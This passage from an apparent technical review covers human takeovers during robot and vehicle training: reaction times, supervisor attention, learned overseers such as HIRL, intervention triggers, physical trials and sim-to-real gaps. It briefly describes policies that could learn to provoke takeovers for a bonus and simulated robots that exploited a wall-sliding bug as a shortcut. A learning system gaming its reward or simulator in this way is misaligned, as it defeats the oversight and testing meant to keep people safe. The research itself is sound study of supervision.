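Learning from takeovers works only if the supervisor acts in time and does something better than the machine would have. People sometimes react too late, and their attention wanders, which is one reason researchers have tried to have learned programs do part of the job.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. One analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds,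 with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres a second, so it covers 20 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and then needs more distance to brake.

| Time before the supervisor acts | Car at 30 mph | Corridor robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (manufacturers' average) | 15 m | 2.3 m |
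| 1.5 s | 20 m | 3 m |
| 2.72 s (average in the literature) | 36 m | 5.4 m |

According to Liang and colleagues, takeover times are typically right-skewed, so the average is a poor guide to safety because a minority of drivers need much longer. They also note that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

These studies measure response time from when the car issues a takeover request, but a policy in training usually gives no warning before it steers into a trolley. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls such cases silent failures. The supervisor has to notice the problem before reacting, which takes additional time. On the other hand, someone supervising a half-trained robot expects mistakes and probably has a hand on the controls, whereas drivers in takeover studies may be watching a video when the request comes. The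 published average response times could therefore be too high or too low for training.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment closer to the training situation, in which 32 people supervised a partially automated car in a simulator. When the system reached its limits in a bend, all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, including the time to get their hands back on the wheel. In a second scenario the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half the participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

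Warnings help only if they come early enough. The two real cars in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, far less time than the average driver needs. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues add that far too much notice can also do harm, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

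### Loss of attention

Reaction times are of little use for judging a supervisor who isn't looking. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes partial automation as turning the driver from an operator into a supervisor. There are reasons to expect people to do this job badly. One hypothesis in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* is that a driver with too little to do becomes underaroused and therefore less vigilant. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness from fatigue, which long passive monitoring can cause even in someone who isn't sleepy. Either can reduce a driver's ability to understand what is happening on the road.

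None of this evidence shows how quickly attention declines over an hour of robot training. Attention can fail completely, though. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that the backup driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching television on a phone.

### What people do when they take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good human takeovers are. Eight people experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The humans controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 time steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and a value function, which let them estimate how many steps the robot still needed after any given action.

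By this estimate, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30% of whole takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the human stepped in, and in 83% it made slower progress than the reference policy would have made. People also did worse in takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations. The average takeover action left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps remaining as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations.

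These results are a problem for methods such as HG-DAgger that copy the supervisor, but they don't show that people are bad at preventing collisions, because the measure counts steps to the goal. A supervisor who backs a delivery robot away from a glass door scores worse on this measure, even when that is the right thing to do.

The study also challenges the common assumption, used in Luo and colleagues' model for RLIF, that the supervisor reacts to the action the machine is proposing at that moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the quality of the current action hardly differed between steps with and without a takeover. Recent progress did differ, as people tended to step in after the robot had been stuck or slipping back for a while. On unseen data, a model based on recent progress detected 61% of human takeover steps, while one based on the current action detected 45%. Neither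 model was accurate, and even with the progress model, the human had left the robot alone in about five in six of the steps it flagged.

The instructions may partly explain this finding, because participants were told to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. The tasks also involved no danger. A person guarding a robot among pedestrians would presumably react to danger, which often arises while the robot is making good progress.

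The choice of model for a simulated expert can change how learning methods rank. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two of the tasks, and compared the resulting ranking with those from simulated supervisors. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled reproduced the human ranking exactly. One that reacted to individual bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, which did less well with people.

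Their own learning method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore and adds a small bonus to the value of the human's actions. If the bonus spread back to earlier steps, the policy would learn to provoke takeovers, as in the failure that Peng and colleagues described. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. One learns from the task reward alone and supplies all estimates of future reward, and the other adds the bonus only at the step where the human acted.

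### Taking over too early

In *RoG-DAgger*, a supervisor could take over too late or too early. A delay of 0.3 seconds more than doubled one kind of collision, but early takeovers left the policy with less experience of the situations it most needed to learn about.

The method's automatic trigger activates only when help is necessary and still possible. When an emergency stop seems necessary, a simple model of vehicle motion predicts whether braking along the current path would prevent the collision. If so, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise, the program searches for a combination of swerving and braking that would prevent the collision, and if it finds one, the expert takes over to carry it out. If it finds none and the danger is imminent, the car brakes.

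The researchers compared this trigger with older ones on the same recorded drives. In drives that ended in a collision, 82% of its first activations came within the last two seconds before impact, compared with 51% for the best older trigger, which assumes that everyone keeps moving at constant velocity. The new trigger activated in that window for 65% of the collisions, compared with 50% for the older one. In drives without a collision, the new trigger activated a third to a half as often.

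Training with the older triggers collected about three times as much data, but the resulting policy completed 67.4% of test routes, almost the same as before the extra training. With the new trigger and expert, the policy completed 73.3%. Giving the older version the new expert didn't help, so the timing of takeovers is the likelier explanation for the difference. The researchers hypothesize that early takeovers hide critical situations from the policy, but they did not test this directly.

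These experiments all ran in simulation, with an expert that responds instantly. A human can't wait until braking is no longer enough, because reacting takes another second and a half. On a physical car, the supervisor has to step in well before the most instructive moment, so some of the benefit of good timing is probably lost.

### Skill and workload

Supervision would be easier to provide if people could take breaks, or if anyone could do it. *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined both possibilities with 40 people in a driving simulator. The car had to overtake other vehicles on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing, and the policy controlled only the steering. Turning the wheel by more than 5 degrees started a takeover, and holding it still for 0.2 seconds ended it. The learning algorithm copied a human action only if its value function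 rated that action above the policy's own, and it gave human guidance less weight as training went on.

Ten people supervised training in two ways. In continuous supervision, they watched all 500 episodes. In intermittent supervision, they watched 30 out of every 100, and the experimenters switched the screens off for the rest. The takeover rate was 25% with continuous supervision and 15% with intermittent supervision. The policies reached about the same reward by the end, and the participants found intermittent supervision less demanding. In episodes without human guidance, the average reward was −0.26 with continuous supervision and −0.42 with intermittent supervision. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), but ten people are too few to rule out a real one. The participants had also had more practice by the time they did continuous supervision.

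Intermittent supervision is a good way to save effort in a simulator, but on a physical robot, turning supervision off for 70% of the training would leave crashes unprevented during that time.

To test whether practice matters, Wu and colleagues compared these ten people, who had practised in the simulator, with ten newcomers who had not. The policies averaged a reward of −0.21 with practised supervisors and −0.48 with newcomers. They report a p-value of 0.11 and conclude that the method doesn't require particular proficiency. But if the published standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 describe the variation between people, a standard test instead gives a p-value of about 0.001, and practice probably did help. Half of the newcomers had no driving licence. This made no significant difference, but with five people in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

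Whether human guidance helped also depended on the learning rule. In five new traffic scenarios, the policy trained with Wu and colleagues' method completed every test drive. A learner without human help completed 84.6%, while two other methods that used human takeovers did worse, completing 76.9% and 65.3%.

### Training a program to replace the supervisor

Breaks and better timing reduce the work only so far, since reinforcement learning may need millions of steps. Saunders and colleagues tried to replace the human altogether in 2017, in the same set of experiments that revealed the forgetting problem in Pong. Their method, HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), trains a learned overseer, a classifier that copies the supervisor's decisions about when to intervene:

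1. An untrained agent plays a slowed-down Atari game while a person watches every frame. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, a safe action takes its place and the agent receives a penalty.
2. After 4.5 hours the game pauses. The records of what the person blocked and allowed become the training data for the overseer, a neural network that looks at the screen and the proposed action.
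3. The overseer takes the person's place, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The overseer stays on for good, so that the agent can't cause a catastrophe by forgetting.

The overseer scores each action, and HIRL blocks those that score above a threshold. A low threshold misses few catastrophes but blocks many harmless actions. The researchers started with a low threshold and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

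The researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe, since nothing in an Atari game is really harmful. In Pong, it was moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the supervisors, two of the researchers, had to recognise danger but did not have to play well.

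Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong overseer also worked for other agents, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, HIRL cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate a robot making ten decisions a second would still crash about every 17 minutes.

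An earlier version of the Road Runner overseer worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent's behaviour had changed as it learned, and it had reached situations that the overseer misjudged because they looked different from the overseer's training examples. A test on data from the human phase can't reveal this kind of failure, because all of those data came from an earlier policy.

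Errors by the human supervisors had made the problem worse. The researchers reviewed the 20,000 training frames, found wrong labels, and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained overseer let through 0.0001 deaths per frame instead of 0.002, about one-twentieth as many. A program that learns from a supervisor's momentary lapse can repeat the mistake for as long as it runs, even though the lapse may have done no harm at the time.

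### Why a safer learner needs a more expensive overseer

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the overseer needs as examples. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the overseer had 120 examples to learn from:

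0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s, or about 4.4 hours

After 200,000 frames the agent had largely learned to stay out of the zone, and attempts had become as rare as 1 in 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, they would have needed

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

That is 110 days without sleep, or 67 working weeks of 40 hours, to teach a program to recognise one strip of a screen.

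The overseer can learn to recognize danger only from examples of it, and a safe learner provides very few. As the learner improves, the person spends nearly all of the time confirming that nothing is wrong, which is the kind of work most likely to wear down attention. The overseer is still necessary, because a robot that takes ten steps a second and attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps will attempt one about every 2.8 hours.

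Navigation would probably be harder than Pong, because collisions are more varied than entries into a fixed zone. Suppose the corridor robot's overseer needs 120 examples of the robot heading for a small child, and this happens once in a million steps. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to process an observation, so collecting the examples would take at least 139 days. They estimate that the video game Montezuma's Revenge would take a year or more, because the agent would have to reach many rooms before it had met every ledge it could fall from.

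They suggest several ways to reduce it. An agent could lower ρ by looking for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, perhaps after practising this in a simulator. An overseer that learns from fewer examples lowers N, and people could help by explaining why an action is dangerous instead of just blocking it. A learner that needs less experience doesn't always help, because it may stop attempting catastrophes before the overseer has seen enough of them. The person could also rest while the agent is far from danger, but then a program has to decide when to call the person back, and it must never miss a new kind of danger.

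### Programs that decide when help is needed

ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, is one attempt at such a program. According to *RoG-DAgger*, it asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when a separately trained network predicts a high risk of failure. *RoG-DAgger* argues that both estimates can become unreliable in dangerous situations that did not occur in training. The first Road Runner overseer failed for essentially the same reason.

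Two systems from 2026 go further and let a program make most of the corrections. The first, *UniIntervene*, monitors a learned estimate of how close the robot is to finishing its task. It adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and steps in when the total gets too high. A single low estimate doesn't trigger an intervention, because a robot often has to pass through an awkward position to make progress. When the program steps in, it searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation that ended well, and a second policy steers the robot towards that outcome. On five tasks with a physical robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL, a standard method that relies on human takeovers. Average success rose from 81% to 88%.

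Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training which of three controllers to use: the policy itself, a routine that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or a program written around the structure of the task. Too much help would hide how good the policy had become, so the system regularly withdraws all automatic help for a short time. If the policy does well, the next test is longer. The researchers compared four systems on five tasks, again with one physical arm:

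| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| *UniIntervene* | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL takes its corrections from a single successful demonstration. In one case, its gripper closed without grasping the ring, and the arm continued along the demonstrated path without it. *UniIntervene++* reopened the gripper and tried again.

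The 0.8% figure overstates the policy's independence. Automatic and human help together controlled 56% of the training steps, although on one task the policy's own share rose from 36% to 91% as it improved. Much of the human work had also moved to an earlier stage, when somebody has to write the task program. In a follow-up test on two tasks, the finished policies never succeeded without that program.

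The amount of human control is also an unreliable measure for comparing systems. Both papers include a task in which the arm wipes a whiteboard. HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of the steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second, though its success rate was 85% in both. The setups may have differed, but a human operator's habits could easily account for part of the gap.

More importantly, the measure counts only the time a person spends steering. With *UniIntervene++*, the person who stands by as a backstop steers for about 28 seconds an hour and watches for the rest. Under the formula by Saunders and colleagues, which counts every observation a person has to check, such a system would save no labour. It might also make the supervisor less reliable, if having too little to do reduces vigilance.

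Neither system has been shown to be capable of supervising navigation. An arm that fails to pick up a ring loses a few seconds and can try again, so a program that detects stalled progress catches many of its problems. A delivery robot heading for a glass door at full speed makes good progress until it hits the door, so the program will not intervene unless its estimate of progress accounts for glass doors.

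## Real robots and vehicles trained under human supervision

Several research groups have used human takeovers to train real robots and vehicles to navigate. In these trials, the sensors were noisy, the machines responded with a delay, and the supervisor had to react in real time. Most of the machines were small or slow, and researchers seldom let the trained policy drive without someone ready to take over.

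### A drone among foam pillars

Wang and colleagues first tried IARL, which penalises takeovers and copies the supervisor's rescues, on a simulated drone. It had to cross a 10-metre square scattered with walls and buckets. The reward for each step was

r = max(5 + 20v_d − 50v², 0)

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and v_d is its speed towards the goal. Flying straight at the goal at 0.2 m/s earns 7, the maximum, while hovering on the spot earns 5.

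A simulated expert supervised the training. A route planner with a complete map did the steering, and a model trained on 50,000 frames of human supervision decided when to take over. The expert prevented about 95% of collisions. Wang and colleagues discarded the episodes that still ended in a collision because they wanted the policy to learn only from takeovers, but a physical drone would have crashed in each of those episodes.

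The finished policies then flew alone through ten unfamiliar scenes. These are the average collision rates over the last five rounds of testing:

| Method | Flights ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| IARL | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 22.5% |
| DAgger | 24% |
| Copying recorded flights | 40% |
| IARL without its imitation term | 42% |

Five rounds of ten scenes make 50 flights, but 22.5% of 50 is not a whole number, so the methods evidently did not all make the same number of flights. The table also leaves out flights that got stuck. In one scene the ordinary reinforcement learner flew into a dead end and stopped, which avoids a collision and still earns 5 points a step. IARL found its way out and generally kept further from obstacles.

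The version without imitation had an acceptable reward and takeover rate while the simulated expert was present. It collided often only when it flew alone, because it had never learned what to do in the situations where the expert had stepped in.

The physical drone was 38 cm across, weighed 1.6 kg and flew among foam-board pillars. Wang and colleagues started with the policy from simulation and adjusted it using 100,000 frames of human flying, or about 2.8 hours at ten frames a second. A person with a remote control then supervised further training in rounds of about 20 passes of about 25 seconds each. After every 20,000 frames, the drone flew through two separate test layouts.

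The takeover rate fell substantially, but not as far as in simulation, where it had dropped below 1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy depth images and to a delay of up to 0.3 or 0.4 seconds between an observation and the resulting decision. They considered it too dangerous to fly the physical drone without the supervisor, so its unsupervised collision rate, which was 0% in simulation, is unknown. They also don't report how many collisions occurred during physical training.

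### Seven minutes in a corridor

Peng and colleagues used PVP4Real to train a four-wheeled delivery robot in a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with obstacles on the floor and people walking about. The policy started untrained and received only colour and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or just under seven minutes of supervision, and the whole session fitted into 15 minutes. They also tested their policies without human help.

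They compared the result with a policy that copied about 2,000 steps of human driving, in 20 trials of each task:

| Task | PVP4Real | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along an empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Pass stationary obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Pass a moving person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 100% | 60% |

In the last task, the person left after two seconds and the robot had to start moving again. A trial failed if the robot hit something or got stuck. PVP4Real failed 5 of its 80 trials and copying failed 44, but Peng and colleagues do not say how many of these failures were collisions. The copied policy hit a person standing in its path at least once and tended to get stuck facing a wall.

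An 85% success rate is low for a robot that has to pass many obstacles. The obstacles stood 5 metres apart, and each one the robot passed counted as a success. If each trial was a single obstacle and failures were independent, the robot would pass three in a row, about as many as fit in the corridor, only 61% of the time.

The comparison shows that a few minutes of supervised practice can teach a robot more than a similar amount of recorded driving. It doesn't show that PVP4Real is better than other ways of learning from takeovers, because Peng and colleagues didn't test any of those on the physical robots. Copying is also a weak baseline if it fails in an empty corridor three times out of four.

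In a second task, this robot and a four-legged one followed a person across an empty car park at about four metres. With PVP4Real, the four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that nobody had shown it during training. The copied policy failed on sharp turns every time. The wheeled robot's success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. These are good results for tracking a person, but the task did little to test collision avoidance because the car park was empty.

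### A vehicle on campus roads

The trial closest to ordinary driving took place at Tianjin University, where Li and colleagues (not the group behind HACO) developed H-DSAC. They first tried it in MetaDrive, with 20 scenes for training and 10 for testing. In the table, DSAC is the algorithm H-DSAC builds on, run without a supervisor.

| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Test violations per episode | Test success |
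|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 2.10 | 30% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.39 | 97% |

The supervisor drove for about 30% of H-DSAC's training steps. H-DSAC had about a twelfth as many violations per step as DSAC, a much larger advantage than HACO had over SAC in HACO's own benchmark. This may be partly because SAC did worse in the H-DSAC study, with nearly three times as many training violations as in the HACO study.

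H-DSAC's finished policy also had a third fewer violations than DSAC's, a difference larger than the spread between runs. This is better evidence than HACO's that supervised training can improve safety in deployment, although it comes from three runs of H-DSAC and only ten test scenes. H-DSAC's success rate was higher too, at 83% against 77%, but that difference is within the spread between runs.

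The physical vehicle then learned from scratch on campus roads. Its software converted laser, camera and radar measurements into the kind of distance readings that MetaDrive supplies. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or nearly 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues report about two hours.

For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved more or less at random and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though unsteadily, and needed less help. At around 50,000 steps it began to meet pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose again for a while. By 80,000 steps it could complete the training route without a takeover. If it needed none for the rest of training, it drove for about 33 minutes without the driver taking over.

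In tests, the vehicle completed its training route, stopping for a crossing pedestrian. On a second route, it steered around an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy intersection. Li and colleagues show that a vehicle can learn basic driving on real roads in an afternoon. They also conclude that H-DSAC learns in the real world with low safety costs, but they don't report how many collisions the physical vehicle had or how many test runs it made.

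### Earlier trials with cars

In 2018, Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a full-size car driving on a real road. Software placed virtual parked cars in its path. One person saw these on a display and supervised the policy with a second steering wheel, while a safety driver watched the actual road.

Each trained policy drove through five layouts, a total of roughly a kilometre judging by the published rates. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that there are too few data for statistical significance.

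Their simulations also tested the "doubt" signal, which measures how much the policy's networks disagree. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations with doubt below the learned threshold, and 7.5 when it started above it. Doubt therefore helps predict collisions, but the collision rate in situations classed as safe was still far too high for driving on a road.

Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a single right turn. In their simulations, EIL learned faster than HG-DAgger. On the physical car it was slower:

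| Method | Steps until consistently free of collisions | Steps driven by the human |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 560 | 223 |
| EIL | 1,120 | 311 |
| Copying | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 |

The HG-DAgger policy also stayed slightly further from obstacles, averaging 44 cm compared with EIL's 40 cm. But it weaved, and its steering was 60% jerkier than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues suggest that HG-DAgger learned mostly from abrupt rescues, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving between them. The physical test therefore supports the claim that EIL drives more smoothly, but not that it learns faster or more safely.

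### Wheelchairs and delivery robots on pavements

Trials from 2026 cover longer distances in public places. They mostly use takeovers to adjust a policy already trained by imitation, and they report takeovers more prominently than collisions.

In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted an electric wheelchair with a camera and a computer, and trained its policy on 170 hours of video from remotely driven delivery robots and about three hours of wheelchair driving. One rider then supervised it on five drives, taking over 1,117 times in five hours, or once every 16 seconds. Huang and colleagues apply each correction to the four seconds before the takeover, to allow for the rider's delay in reacting, whereas Cai and colleagues extend it to predicted future states.

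On a 1.6-kilometre route through a city, this adjustment raised the average distance between takeovers from 29 to 57 metres. A second run with the adjusted policy gave a similar figure. But the rider's share of the driving time fell only from 8.2% to 6.6%, so takeovers lasted longer on average. On a 2.8-kilometre route, the average distance rose from 20.9 to 21.7 metres, and the rider still had to drive for more than a quarter of the time.

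At first, 34% of the takeovers corrected mechanical errors, such as sideways drift, rather than the policy's decisions. After Huang and colleagues added a program to compensate for these errors, the share fell to 10%. Because the joystick springs back to the centre, a single correction often registers as several short pushes, so they count pushes less than two seconds apart as one takeover. They do not report the number of collisions.

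In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a delivery robot's policy using about 13,000 frames of takeover data, some of which came from a planning program in simulation. Two measures of how often an operator had to intervene fell by 40% and 52%.

Route completion is a poor measure of safety in such trials. In both *AURA* (2026) and *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a human operator intervenes when the robot gets into difficulty and the run then continues, so every run reaches its destination however badly the policy drives.

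### How far these conditions are from a road

The six trials of named methods differ in almost every respect that affects safety:

| Method | Machine and surroundings | Speed | Supervised practice | Test of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Car, virtual obstacles | Not stated | Not stated | Five layouts, no collisions |
| IARL | Drone, foam pillars | 0.2 m/s (target) | Not stated | Only with a supervisor |
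| EIL | Model car, one corner | About 1 m/s | About 4 minutes | Number of runs not stated |
| PVP4Real | Delivery robot, corridor | Not stated | 7 minutes | 80 trials, 5 failures |
| H-DSAC | Vehicle, campus roads | Not stated | 2.8 hours | Number of runs not stated |
| *ChairNav* | Wheelchair, city pavements | About 1 m/s | 5 hours | Only with a rider in control |

The missing speeds matter because they determine how far a vehicle travels during a delay. In 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the IARL drone travels 6 to 8 centimetres at its target speed, and a car at 30 mph travels 4 to 5 metres. If the supervisor needs another 1.5 seconds to react, the drone travels less than 40 centimetres before the intervention takes effect, while the car travels about 25 metres. A supervisor who reacts fast enough for the drone might therefore be far too slow for the car.

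The consequences of a failure differ even more. At these speeds, a 1,500 kg car has about four million times the kinetic energy of the drone. Wang and colleagues thought it unsafe to fly even the drone without a supervisor, so the same test with a car in traffic would be much harder to justify.

Most of these trials also took place in easier surroundings than a public road. The corridor tests used a few staged situations, and the people who stepped in front of the robot knew they were in an experiment. The campus vehicle drove in ordinary traffic, but only for a few hours, so it had little chance of encountering anything rare.

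### Why a falling takeover rate does not measure safety

Researchers often treat a falling takeover rate as a sign that the machine is becoming safer. A simple model shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the policy, driving alone, would cause d collisions an hour. The supervisor catches a share c of them in time, and also takes over u times an hour for other reasons, such as a robot that is stuck or drives uncomfortably. Then

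takeovers per hour = c·d + u

collisions per hour under supervision = (1 − c)·d

Suppose a robot would collide twice an hour on its own (d = 2). Its supervisor prevents 95% of those collisions (c = 0.95) and also takes over ten times an hour when there is no collision to prevent (u = 10). This gives 11.9 takeovers an hour and one collision every ten hours. If training makes the ride smoother and u falls to 3, takeovers fall to 4.9 an hour, but the robot would still collide twice an hour on its own. If the supervisor then grows complacent and catches only half of the dangers, takeovers fall to 4 an hour, while collisions under supervision rise tenfold, to one an hour.

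The trials contain examples of each part of this model. People often take over because progress has stalled, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found with a simulated robot arm, and this adds to u. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes six outdoor runs, each more than an hour long, in which the operator intervened twice. The operator first made an emergency stop because the robot would have had to enter the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck and could not detect fast-moving cars. The other intervention was to move a misplaced traffic cone. The robot also bumped into another robot and drove on without intervention, so a count of interventions would miss this collision even though it would include the cone.

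The danger d also depends on where the machine drives. The campus vehicle needed more takeovers once it met traffic, although its driving had not become worse. With the adjusted policy, the wheelchair went 57 metres between takeovers on one route and 22 on another. A takeover rate can therefore fall only because the route has become easier.

The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the policy faces the same situations with and without a supervisor. When a supervisor takes over near an obstacle, the policy does not have to handle what would have happened next. Without a supervisor, the policy remains in that situation and may make it worse. The version of IARL without imitation had an acceptable takeover rate with the expert present, but collided in 42% of its flights alone.

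Estimating takeovers from failures is just as uncertain. *SidewalkBench* (2026) found that the best policy in its simulator failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, and estimated that a delivery robot would therefore need 13.6 takeovers on a typical two-kilometre journey. The estimate assumes that the operator catches every failure and never takes over for any other reason (c = 1 and u = 0), and that the simulator's failure rate holds on a real pavement.

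A falling takeover rate is still useful evidence that a machine is learning, provided the same attentive supervisor applies the same standard on the same route. To measure deployment safety, researchers can let the policy drive alone where a collision would do little harm, as Peng and colleagues did in their corridor. Where that is too dangerous, they can predict what would have happened without each takeover, as Sygkounas and colleagues did for their simulated car, but the predictions may be wrong.

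## Policies trained in simulation and tested on real machines

A policy can drive alone in a simulator for thousands of hours while the simulator counts every collision. How far that count applies to a physical machine depends on the transfer gap, which can make the machine more dangerous than its simulated version or, though this is discussed less often, safer.

### Where the gap comes from

A learned policy adapts closely to the world it trained in. If a simulated robot can cut past a door frame with five centimetres to spare and never touch it, training rewards the shortcut. If the physical robot's depth camera then misjudges the frame's position by eight centimetres, the robot makes the same turn and hits the frame.

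Delay causes a different kind of collision. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) allows for up to 0.1 seconds between an observation and the policy's response, based on measurements, and up to 0.04 seconds more before a command takes effect. In 0.14 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 21 centimetres, so a robot that cuts in front of them has that much less room than it would have had in training without delay.

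A robot's motors and tyres determine how quickly it responds to a command. Xu and colleagues consider robots whose speed takes between 0.32 and 1.12 seconds to rise to the commanded value. If the speed approaches that value exponentially, the slowest-responding robot ends up about 36 centimetres behind the fastest when sidestepping a trolley at 1 m/s, and its rear corner may hit the trolley. Worn tyres on a wet floor have a similar effect.

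The moving obstacles in Xu and colleagues' simulator change direction at random and ignore the robot, but real people react to it. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor may move to the same side as the robot, and both may then correct in the same direction again. Simulated people can also be too cooperative. If they always give way, the policy may learn to keep going and then hit a real pedestrian who is looking at a phone.

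The simulator in *GLST* (2026) left out objects that move when touched, and the paper lists this among the reasons its robot did worse outside simulation. A real robot could, for example, push a chair into someone's legs.

Simulators also contain mistakes that a policy can exploit. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), virtual robots that ran into a wall slid along it, and the policies learned to use this as a shortcut. A physical robot that tries the same thing scrapes the wall or gets stuck.

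To compare some of these causes, Xu and colleagues took a policy trained without disturbances and tested it with one disturbance at a time, in simulated scenes with moving obstacles. Hiding some of the moving obstacles from the policy lowered its success rate the most, by more than 5 percentage points. Sensor noise, delay and altered motor response each lowered it by about 1 to 3 points. All the disturbances together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded scenes. These figures depend on the size of the disturbances. For example, they hid each obstacle with a probability of 30%, which they call a conservative estimate of how often their detector fails. The experiment also ran entirely in simulation, so it could not include causes that nobody had thought of.

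A slow onboard computer adds to the problem. A version of the policy trained with disturbances had a success rate among moving obstacles of 88% at fifty decisions a second, 87% at ten and 73% at two.

### Changing the simulator and the policy's inputs

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator during training so that the policy can't rely on any one version of it. In the last stage of training, Xu and colleagues added random noise and delays, hid obstacles, and varied the strength of the robot's response to commands by up to 40% in either direction. They tried this with two kinds of network and tested all the policies under disturbances:

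| Network | Success without randomisation | Success with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the present moment | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| Sees the last two seconds | 90.5% | 94.1% |

A network with a memory can keep avoiding a person who has briefly disappeared from the sensor data, which a network without one cannot do. This can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all of the first network's drop in success came in scenes without moving obstacles, where its success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Randomisation can therefore do harm, and it only protects against errors that the designers thought to include.

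Another remedy is to simplify the policy's input. Simulated and real photographs differ in many details, but a distance of two metres is the same in both. Xu and colleagues convert camera and laser data into 144 distances, plus the position, speed and size of up to five moving obstacles. For cars, *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines randomisation with an image that keeps only the type of each object.

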